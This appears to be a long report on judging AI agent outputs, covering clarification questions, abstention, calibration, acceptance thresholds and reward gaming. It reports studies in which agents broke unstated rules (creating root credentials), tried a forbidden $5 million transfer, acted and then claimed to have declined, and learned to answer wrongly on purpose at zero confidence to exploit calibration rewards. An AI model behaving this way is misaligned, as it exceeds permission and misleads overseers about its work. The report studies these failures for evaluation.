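| Context unclear | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraint unclear | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, but even then they asked nothing in more than two thirds of runs. When a constraint was missing, they asked nothing in 95% of runs. They finished these tasks as often as they did with the complete request, and every finished run broke a rule. In a task to create a storage bucket, all three runs without the stated restriction opened an account profile and a packet of root credentials.

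The 0% is partly due to the scoring, which holds agents to rules that nobody told them. That may be unfair to the agent, but the recipient still has to deal with the consequences. This failure is also the hardest to spot from the result, because the work looks complete.

No one answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the outcome with the same system's average outcome on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, the estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents had asked in so few runs. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that one question would have gotten the agent all the missing information.

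In the same figures, about 16% of the silent runs succeeded when the goal was missing. The study estimates that about 80% of the runs that asked would have succeeded if they had received complete answers. The overall success rate on complete requests was 76.5%. So silence is associated with failure when something important is missing, but an agent with a complete request usually succeeds without asking. The comparison between silent runs and runs that asked is rough, because the 80% is an estimate and the two groups may have been working on different tasks.

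The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked for clarification. Averaged over the incomplete requests, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but 3.0% in OpenClaw. A recipient therefore can't treat a lack of questions as a sign of the model's confidence without knowing how often that model asks in that harness.

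### Asking before the work starts

HiL-Bench and AM-Bench can't show how much an agent gains from a proper conversation with the user, but *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer. Its 100 tasks were built from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request for new software and could question a simulated client without limit. It then had to write the software with no further contact.

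GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models, delivering software that passed every test on 67% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 did so on 63%, Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%, and GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest, on 39%.

Li and colleagues also varied what two of the models could find out:

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions before coding | Complete requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
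| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

This is strong evidence that questions can improve the work, because the researchers changed whether the agent could ask and kept the tasks the same. It doesn't show how often agents would ask unprompted, since the instructions told them to clarify important details. Even with that instruction, the agent ended a typical conversation when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model.

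When requirements were unclear at the start, the agents did worse if they could keep asking questions while they coded than if they had to finish asking first. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 26% instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's was 13% instead of 39%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. Another possibility is that they started coding with less information because they knew they could ask later.

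This seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where most gaps became apparent only during the work. But the agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the existing files before they finished asking questions. They did badly when they wrote software before the requirements were clear, but reading files or testing ideas first may do no harm.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the agents had understood the answers. In a separate run that started from the same conversation, they asked the agent about 512 individual requirements. When the agent described a requirement correctly, its software met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When it described one wrongly, its software met the requirement 34% to 68% of the time.

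A recipient can use the same check by asking the agent to explain what the software should do in a particular situation. A wrong explanation is a good reason to test that part of the work, but a right one offers limited reassurance. Of the requirements that GPT-6 Astra's software failed to meet, the model had described about two thirds correctly and about a tenth wrongly. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that badly formed data should cause an error, but its code turned the data into an empty list and reported no error.

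### Which questions help

An agent that asks more questions doesn't necessarily get more useful information. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions on behalf of a coding agent before it started work. They tested it on 250 software problems with information removed, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
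|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

The small model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to three problems, so it didn't clearly do better. It recovered about three quarters of the success the agent had lost when the information was removed.

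The training rewarded questions for being new, specific to the problem, answerable and important. To decide what was important, Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much each kind of missing information affected the agent's success. Error messages and other details of the failure seemed to matter most, though the estimates were imprecise. Of the trained model's questions, 26.4% were about these details, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

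The simulated user could answer questions about things a user can see or copy, such as an error report or a version number, but not questions about the software's inner workings, such as the order in which its components ran. Without the reward for asking answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of the problems, barely more than when it asked no questions. Even after the agent received the full training, the simulated user could answer only about 37% of its questions.

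Sometimes the best choice was not to ask. On one problem, GPT-5 nano asked only for things the description already contained, and GPT-5 asked only for things the user couldn't know. The trained model asked nothing, which saved the user's time and lost no information, though this may have been a side effect of the penalties for bad questions.

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B to ask for clarification. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that didn't, with a bonus for the share of gaps it found. Under this scheme, asking a question raises the reward on average if the question has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. The training improved precision, recall and success on held-out tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, but each test set had only 30 tasks.

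### Questions in everyday use

The experiments so far used tasks with deliberate gaps. The best evidence on ordinary work comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic found that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns (stretches of work between messages from the user), while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

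Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on simple ones. Anthropic reports that Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of the time). It stopped to gather diagnostic information 21% of the time and to clarify a vague request only 13% of the time. Many of its questions were therefore about decisions the user might want to make rather than gaps in the request.

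These figures link questions to complexity but not to errors. They don't show whether turns with questions produced better work than turns without, or whether Claude asked when it most needed to. Even on the most complex goals, about 84% of turns contained no request for clarification, so a recipient who treated every silent turn on a complex task as a warning would have to check most of the agent's work.

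### Reading the questions in a log

The recipient should find out whether the agent could ask questions before drawing conclusions from a lack of them. An agent that runs overnight with nobody to answer has to guess or stop. Its log may then contain stated assumptions instead of questions, and the recipient can check them in the same way.

If the agent could ask but didn't, the recipient can list what the request left open that the agent couldn't have found out alone. If the list is empty, the agent's silence isn't a warning sign, however hard the task was. Otherwise, the recipient can look for where the agent settled each item. In HiL-Bench, for example, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. The recipient often knows the right choice, so checking the agent's choice is quicker and more reliable than deciding how worrying its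 silence is.

Agents seldom ask about the limits on what they may do, and a finished result won't show whether an agent broke one. The recipient should separately check which files, accounts and tools the agent used, even if the result looks right.

A question is late if the agent has already done work that depends on the answer. The percentage of the run that has passed is only a rough guide. An agent that spends the first 40% of a run reading files and then asks which format to use has nothing to redo, but one that writes half a report before asking what the report is for may have to start again. When a question comes late, the recipient should check whether the agent revised the earlier work, and be most suspicious if the question was about the goal.

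An irrelevant question asks for something that the request already contains, that the user can't know or that wouldn't change the output. Such questions don't show that the agent was careful, and a long list of them may mean that it didn't understand the task. A relevant question is a better sign, but the recipient still has to check the other gaps in the request and whether the agent used the answer. If the agent asked whether to use calendar or fiscal quarters and the user said fiscal, the dates in the table should match the company's fiscal year.

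## Deciding whether to accept, review or decline the output

The difficulty of the task, the agent's questions and its stated confidence can help a recipient estimate the chance that an output is right. Whether that chance is high enough depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort a review would take.

### The acceptance rule

Let p be the chance that the output is right, R the cost of reviewing it, and L the extra cost of an error that nobody catches, on top of the cost of fixing it. Accepting the output without a review costs (1 − p)L on average, so it is the cheaper choice when

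(1 − p)L < R, or p > 1 − R/L

If missing an error would be 20 times as bad as having to do a review, the recipient should accept only outputs with more than a 95% chance of being right. If it would be only twice as bad, as it might be for a rough internal draft, 50% is enough.

This assumes that a review catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, the threshold becomes 1 − R/(dL). If reviewers find half the errors, for example, the threshold falls from 95% to 90%, because a less effective review is worth doing only when an error is more likely.

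Some outputs aren't worth reviewing. Let D be the cost of getting the work done another way. Declining the output costs D, while reviewing it costs R, plus D if the output is wrong. The average cost of reviewing is therefore R + (1 − p)D, which is less than D only when p > R/D. If redoing the work costs four times as much as a review, the recipient should decline any output with less than a 25% chance of being right. The recipient can also run the agent again, which worked well for the doubtful research runs described earlier.

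### A batch of 200 outputs

The rule fails if the recipient uses an overconfident agent's stated confidence as p. In this invented batch, an undetected error again costs 20 times as much as a review:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 49 | 1 | 98% |
| 97% | 70 | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |

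A recipient who believes the stated confidence accepts the 120 outputs in the first two rows and expects two or three of them to be wrong, but 15 are. Accepting those 15 is as bad for the recipient as doing 300 reviews. The 80 reviews of the other outputs bring the total to the equivalent of 380 reviews, so the recipient would have done better to review all 200 outputs.

If earlier outputs had the same success rates as these at each confidence level, recalibration lowers 97% to 80%, and only the first row clears the threshold. The recipient then accepts 50 outputs, one of which is wrong, and reviews the other 150. Counting the missed error as equivalent to 20 reviews, the total is 170.

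The table shows what happens at other thresholds:

| Outputs accepted | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted outputs | Reviews | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | — | 200 | 200 |
| Stated 99% | 25% | 2% | 150 | 170 |
| Stated 97% or more | 60% | 12.5% | 80 | 380 |
| Stated 90% or more | 85% | 20.6% | 30 | 730 |
| All | 100% | 29.5% | 0 | 1,180 |

Accepting more outputs saves reviews but lets in more errors, and the outputs added last are the most likely to be wrong. A target for the average error rate can therefore be misleading. A recipient who wants at most 5% errors could add ten outputs from the 97% group to the first 50 and still meet the target, with about 3 of the 60 wrong. But each of those ten has a 20% chance of being wrong, so accepting it is as bad, on average, as having to do four reviews.

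If redoing an output takes four times as much effort as reviewing it, the recipient should also decline the 30 outputs in the last row. This avoids 30 reviews but discards six good outputs, which take as much effort to redo as 24 reviews. The net saving is small, but the number of reviews falls from 150 to 120.

Recalibration helps here only because the agent's confidence identifies a group of outputs that are nearly always right. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence identified no such group among its patches, so even after recalibration, a recipient with these costs could not have accepted any of them without review.

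### How many checked outputs a threshold needs

The recipient also needs enough checked past outputs to know that the group's success rate is above 95%. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 right outputs in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So it takes 59 checked outputs without an error to be about 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%. With one error it takes 93 outputs, and with four errors it takes 181. A record of 49 right out of 50, as in the first row above, is compatible with an error rate of up to 9%.

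It takes 14 outputs without an error to establish an error rate below 20%, and 299 to establish one below 1%.

A reliable agent can fail such a test by chance. An agent with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting 59 outputs right in a row, but a 70% chance of making no more than four errors in 181. A longer test is therefore less likely to reject a reliable agent, and it is also safer for the recipient.

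The test can only use outputs from the group the recipient wants to accept. If that group is a quarter of the agent's work, as in the example, the agent has to produce about 240 outputs to give the recipient 59 to check. Many recipients will never have that many from one agent on one kind of task, so they should treat a 95% threshold as a guess.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) reports this problem with five small open models. The paper sets limits on two risks: answering questions that have no answer, and giving wrong answers to questions that have one. One model answered only one of 28 unanswerable test questions, but the upper bound on its error rate was 16%, above the 15% limit. The test data had only 18 to 22 wrong answers per model, too few to confirm that a threshold blocked more than half of a model's wrong answers.

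When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the thresholds passed in 18 splits for Gemma 2 2B and 68 for Llama-3.1-8B. Whether a threshold passes can thus depend on which tasks are in the sample. Wagner also chose the thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another. If a recipient tries several thresholds on the same outputs and keeps the best one, it will look safer than it is.

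### Why models guess

An agent could apply the acceptance rule itself and abstain when it is too unsure. Accepting a correct output saves one review. Accepting a wrong one also saves a review but causes a loss equal to 20 reviews, so the net loss is 19.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose grading models in the same way. The instructions state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

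p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (although the paper prints 2), 9 at 0.9, and 19 at 0.95, the same as the recipient's loss above.

Ordinary accuracy scores correspond to t = 0. They don't penalize wrong answers, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. For example, a model might know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores about 64% and gives about 36 wrong answers. If it abstains on the 40 questions it doesn't know, it scores 60% and gives none. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the model higher for guessing, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, guessing would score about −44 and abstaining would score 60.

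Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, GPQA and HLE, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Training can create the same incentive to guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a model only for right answers can make its confidence less accurate. Adding a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the reward improved accuracy and calibration.

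### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstention. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai's rule with t = 0.5. In the first results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

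Scores have risen a great deal since then. The firm released a version without the easiest questions in October 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Combined with the other published figures for Carbon and Fable, these scores imply roughly the following:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
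|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |
| Score with no penalty (t = 0) | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | 45 | 2 |
| Score with a penalty of 19 (t = 0.95) | −28 | −350 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but someone who can't check the answers is better off with Carbon. Neither model is reliable enough on these questions for a recipient who needs to be 95% sure. But the test didn't set a 95% threshold, and the models might have abstained more often if it had.

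Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. It is the share of wrong answers among the remaining responses. Carbon's rate is 11%, so when Carbon didn't give the right answer, it usually abstained or gave a partial answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

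A model can guess less often without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. However, these rates measure recall of facts, and they may be very different for an agent that can look things up.

### Requests that call for abstention

Every question in that test has an answer, whether or not the model knows it. Models also receive requests that nobody could fulfil as written. *AbstentionBench*, an earlier test by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), covered such requests with 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises and outdated facts. Across 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining, and training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention worsened even in maths and science,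 the subjects that reasoning models train on most.

Newer models still answer many questions that have no correct option. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, gave five models 500 medical exam questions from MedQA and removed the correct option from half of them. They told the models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. On the questions without a correct option, the models still chose an answer about 70% of the time. A safety prompt that encouraged abstention cut this to about 48%, and a second set of exam questions gave nearly the same averages.

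The models also answered 191 requests that doctors had written to push them into unsafe advice. The table shows how often each model gave an answer when it should have held back:

| Model | No correct option | With safety prompt | Unsafe requests | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 59% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 90% | 76% |
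| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 91% | 82% |

Grok 3 accounts for much of the improvement on the exam questions, but it also became less accurate on questions that did have a correct option. Excluding Grok, the average fell only to 52%, and accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. The prompt is therefore worth using, but it leaves most of the problem in place. The 70% figure may also somewhat overstate overconfidence, because a model told to pick the best answer might reasonably pick the least bad one.

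In one unsafe request, the user asked for notes to send a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, with or without the safety prompt. On a separate set of ordinary health questions, models were much more careful when the danger was obvious. When a question lacked important information, they answered too readily 5% to 36% of the time if it sounded urgent and 73% to 96% of the time if it sounded harmless.

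These were chat models answering questions, and an agent can do more damage because it acts. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a failed tool, that made the second task wrong to carry out. An agent that always acts, or always abstains, never gets both tasks in a pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs.

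On average, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, and abstained on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have done. Recent Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Agents were no more cautious when a task would change something, such as moving money, than when it only required a report. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer they should have refused, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

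Claude Opus 4.7 abstained correctly on 79% of these tasks, the highest rate of any model, but had the worst result on the medical exam questions. So a model's record on one kind of request is a poor guide to whether it will abstain on another.

A recipient can't rely on the agent's last message either. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent held back but didn't clearly say so, which could leave the recipient waiting for work that isn't coming. In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about a tenth of such runs on tasks that involved changing something. When an agent reports that it declined, the recipient should check the log to see whether the agent acted.

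### Confidence and unanswerable questions

An agent's high confidence offers little protection against a false premise in the question. If someone asks an agent to explain why sales fell in March, it can write a plausible explanation even if sales rose. It may be confident because the explanation fits the question, even though the question assumes a drop that didn't happen.

Wagner measured this with questions that his five models had answered correctly, answered wrongly, or should not have answered. Confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words in the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable questions from unanswerable ones with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67. The models' internal states were much better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, at 0.97 to 0.99, but a count of the words in the question reached 0.87.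 Much of the apparent success therefore came from differences in how the two kinds of question were worded.

A harder test used 1,000 questions from Reddit, half of them based on a false assumption. The models' confidence had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, so they were about as confident whether the assumption was true or false. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states reached 0.69 to 0.73. The models had 2 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

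Asking a model to check a question for false assumptions can make it object to sound questions too. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. In one case it claimed that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Using the model's internal state to decide when to give this instruction cut the false objections to 14%, but the model then caught only 42% of the false assumptions. A recipient without access to internal states should therefore check an agent's objections before accepting them.

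A model may not mention a problem even when it can detect one. As Topfer (2026) reports in *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered*, Su and Cardie found that models often recognised 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time in normal use. Those models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar gap in reasoning models, whose internal states reflected that a problem had no solution even when they answered it.

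The chance that an output is right is the chance that the request can be answered multiplied by the chance that the agent answers an answerable request correctly. Suppose the agent's recalibrated confidence is 97%, based on past requests that were all sound. If one new request in ten rests on a mistake and so can't be answered, the chance that the output is right is 0.9 × 0.97, or about 87%, which is below the 95% threshold for acceptance. Even one faulty request in 40 would bring it below 95%. The recipient should therefore include faulty requests in the record used for recalibration, about as often as they occur in practice, and check the facts in a request before relying on the agent's confidence in its answer.

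## Testing whether the signals can be gamed

A threshold based on past outputs works only while the agent's signals indicate reliability as they did in those outputs, and each new version a developer trains can change that relationship. Gaming occurs when training or incentives improve a signal without improving the work. For example, an agent might state lower confidence, ask more questions or write longer traces and still make the same errors.

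### Side effects, scoring rules and misreporting

A signal can change as a side effect of training for something else. For example, there is good evidence that stated confidence tends to rise when developers train models on human preferences or reward them only for right answers.

A signal can also change because training rewards it directly and the model learns to score well in a way the developers didn't intend. Experiments with small models show this clearly for confidence, and there is some evidence of it for questions.

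Deliberate misreporting would mean that the model has a better estimate of its chances but reports a different one to bring about some result. This is much harder to establish, because it requires evidence of the estimate the model didn't report. The shortcut experiments by Zhang and colleagues are suggestive, but the low confidence they found may have been accurate. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues describe a related behaviour, in which GPT-5.3-Codex submitted the same software work several times, even after a prompt told it to reconsider. The agent ignored a warning, but nobody had asked it how confident it was.

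The remedy depends on the cause. If training has raised every confidence score, recalibration can correct them. If the model has learned to fail on purpose and report low confidence, its confidence is accurate, so recalibration won't help. If the model misreports its confidence, its past results are a useful guide only as long as its incentives stay the same.

### How training raises stated confidence

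*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared older open models before and after training on human preferences. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings were spread widely before the training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

Reward models seem to be part of the cause. They are trained on people's choices between answers and then score new answers in people's place. Leng and colleagues added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another, then had reward models compare the two. The models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. Their training data generally contained no explicit confidence scores, so probably nobody intended this.

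The researchers then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school maths problems, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of an 8-billion-parameter model by 6.4 points compared with standard training and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

Rewarding only right answers can make stated confidence useless. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Those figures fit a model that states nearly 100% confidence in every answer, since its confidence would exceed its accuracy by about 37 points. On six other question sets, the training barely changed accuracy (53.3% to 53.9%) but raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

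Training can also make confidence less reliable when that confidence is calculated from the probabilities of the model's output tokens rather than stated by the model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found this effect with two methods that optimise a reward or a preference. By contrast, training Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models, though on one narrow task. In five of six frontier models, stated confidence either didn't help predict correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The models differed consistently in how confident they were, so a high number was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. The study doesn't establish that training caused this, but it is a good reason not to reuse one model's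 confidence threshold for another.

### When a wrong answer earns more

Developers can try to fix overconfidence by rewarding accurate confidence, but a badly designed reward can encourage deliberate errors. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and every answer then loses k × (confidence − outcome)², which is the Brier score multiplied by a constant k. A model that has a chance p of being right and reports p honestly earns, on average,

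p − k × p(1 − p)

If the model instead gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports zero confidence, it scores 0, because it gets no point for correctness and no penalty.

On a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest attempt scores 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 points under the ordinary penalty (k = 1), so trying is worthwhile. If the penalty is doubled (k = 2), the attempt scores 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, and a deliberate error scores higher.

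| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, k = 1 | Honest attempt, k = 2 | Deliberate error at zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

For any k above 1, deliberate errors earn a higher expected reward than honest attempts on questions where the chance of being right is below 1 − 1/k. These are the hard questions, where a recipient most wants to see doubt. If the reward is only the Brier penalty, with no point for correctness, a deliberate error is the best choice on every question the model isn't certain about.

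Measures of confidence can't detect an agent that fails on purpose and reports that it expects to fail. In a hypothetical example, an agent is given 100 tasks on which it has a 90% chance of success and 100 on which it has a 30% chance. One version tries every task and reports those chances. The other fails the hard tasks on purpose and reports zero confidence in them, so its reports on those tasks are also accurate.

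| | Tries every task | Fails hard tasks on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 120 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The second version looks better calibrated by the Brier score, separates right from wrong outputs better, and is less confident on harder tasks. But it completes 30 fewer tasks.

### What makes a reward safe

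Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that doesn't encourage deliberate errors:

1. As confidence rises, f(c) rises and g(c) falls.
2. For any chance p of being right, the model earns most on average by reporting c = p.
3. When the model reports honestly, its average reward rises with its chance of being right.

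The doubled penalty meets the first two conditions but not the third. When confidence is honest, the average reward changes with ability at a rate of f(c) − g(c). Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. A reward that meets the first two conditions therefore also meets the third if, when confidence is almost zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

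Under the Brier scheme, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe only if k is 1 or less. With the doubled penalty (k = 2), the right answer earns −1, which is less than the wrong one earns.

A logarithmic penalty is more dangerous, because the loss for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. Trainers can avoid the problem by making the penalty small enough and disallowing confidence scores very close to zero.

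Damani and colleagues had already proposed the scheme with k = 1. An honest attempt then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which always rises with p. They proved that other scoring rules can work if the penalty is limited and the reward for correctness is large enough. Tan and colleagues extended the result to rewards for correctness that vary with confidence, and showed that averaging the t/(1 − t) rule over many thresholds produces a safe reward.

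In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the combined reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. The improvement carried over only partly to other questions, where ECE was still 0.21.

An earlier method, *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), trains models with a scoring rule for confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding only calibration could lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead penalizes wrong answers and makes abstention a separate option. A model can then decline a question without writing a wrong answer, but too large a penalty could still make it decline work it could have done.

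### Deliberate errors in training experiments

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training three small models with different rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the sources removed, and on the easy problems in DeepMath, a maths dataset.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
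| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Right answers, ordinary Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Right answers, doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Right answers, logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost 16% of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions, 45% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since the model gains most from deliberate errors on the questions it is least likely to get right. On DeepMath it almost entirely stopped giving right answers, and some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

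An unsafe reward doesn't always have this effect. On another set of maths problems, the model trained with the doubled penalty got 31.9% of the hard ones right, compared with 32.3% for the model rewarded only for right answers. Tan and colleagues can't yet predict when a model will learn to exploit the reward.

The theory shows that a safe reward rules out one bad incentive, but training can still go wrong for other reasons. Accuracy was mostly similar across the safe schemes, but a model trained with one of them, a mixture of Brier and logarithmic penalties, got only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems right. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show how often such failures happen in the training of leading agents.

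### Questions asked for credit

An agent can game rewards for asking questions in a different way, by asking a relevant question and ignoring the answer. Ask-F1 includes precision, so an agent that asks many irrelevant questions gets a low score. But neither precision nor recall measures whether the agent used the answers.

Repeating a relevant question also seems to raise Ask-F1. Suppose an agent working on a task with five gaps asks one relevant question and four irrelevant ones. Precision and recall are both 20%, so Ask-F1 is 20%. If it repeats the relevant question 15 times, 16 of its 20 questions are relevant, so precision rises to 80% and Ask-F1 to 32%, although the agent has learned nothing new.

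Trinh and colleagues closed this loophole in training by penalising repeated questions as well as irrelevant ones, but weak questions can still raise the score. In a task with four gaps, the points for each question alone would make a question worth asking only if it had more than a 25% chance of finding a new gap. The coverage bonus lowers that threshold to about 15%.

The reward did not depend on completing the task, so an agent could have earned full marks by asking about every gap and submitting an empty file. Success on the held-out tasks rose anyway, which is good evidence that the model learned more than how to earn the reward. However, every gap in the benchmark was essential to success by design, so better questions were more likely to help there than in ordinary work.

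In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) separated the reward for asking at the right time from the reward for asking something useful. Their method, CIGAsk, adds 0.3 points when the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 when it asks about a clear request or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. It scores usefulness by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer.

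The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about financial tables. All four versions were also rewarded for correct final answers. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the final answer matched the correct one when the model had asked something.

| Extra rewards | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
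| Timing and usefulness | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |
| Timing only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.700 |
| Usefulness only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.733 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.657 |

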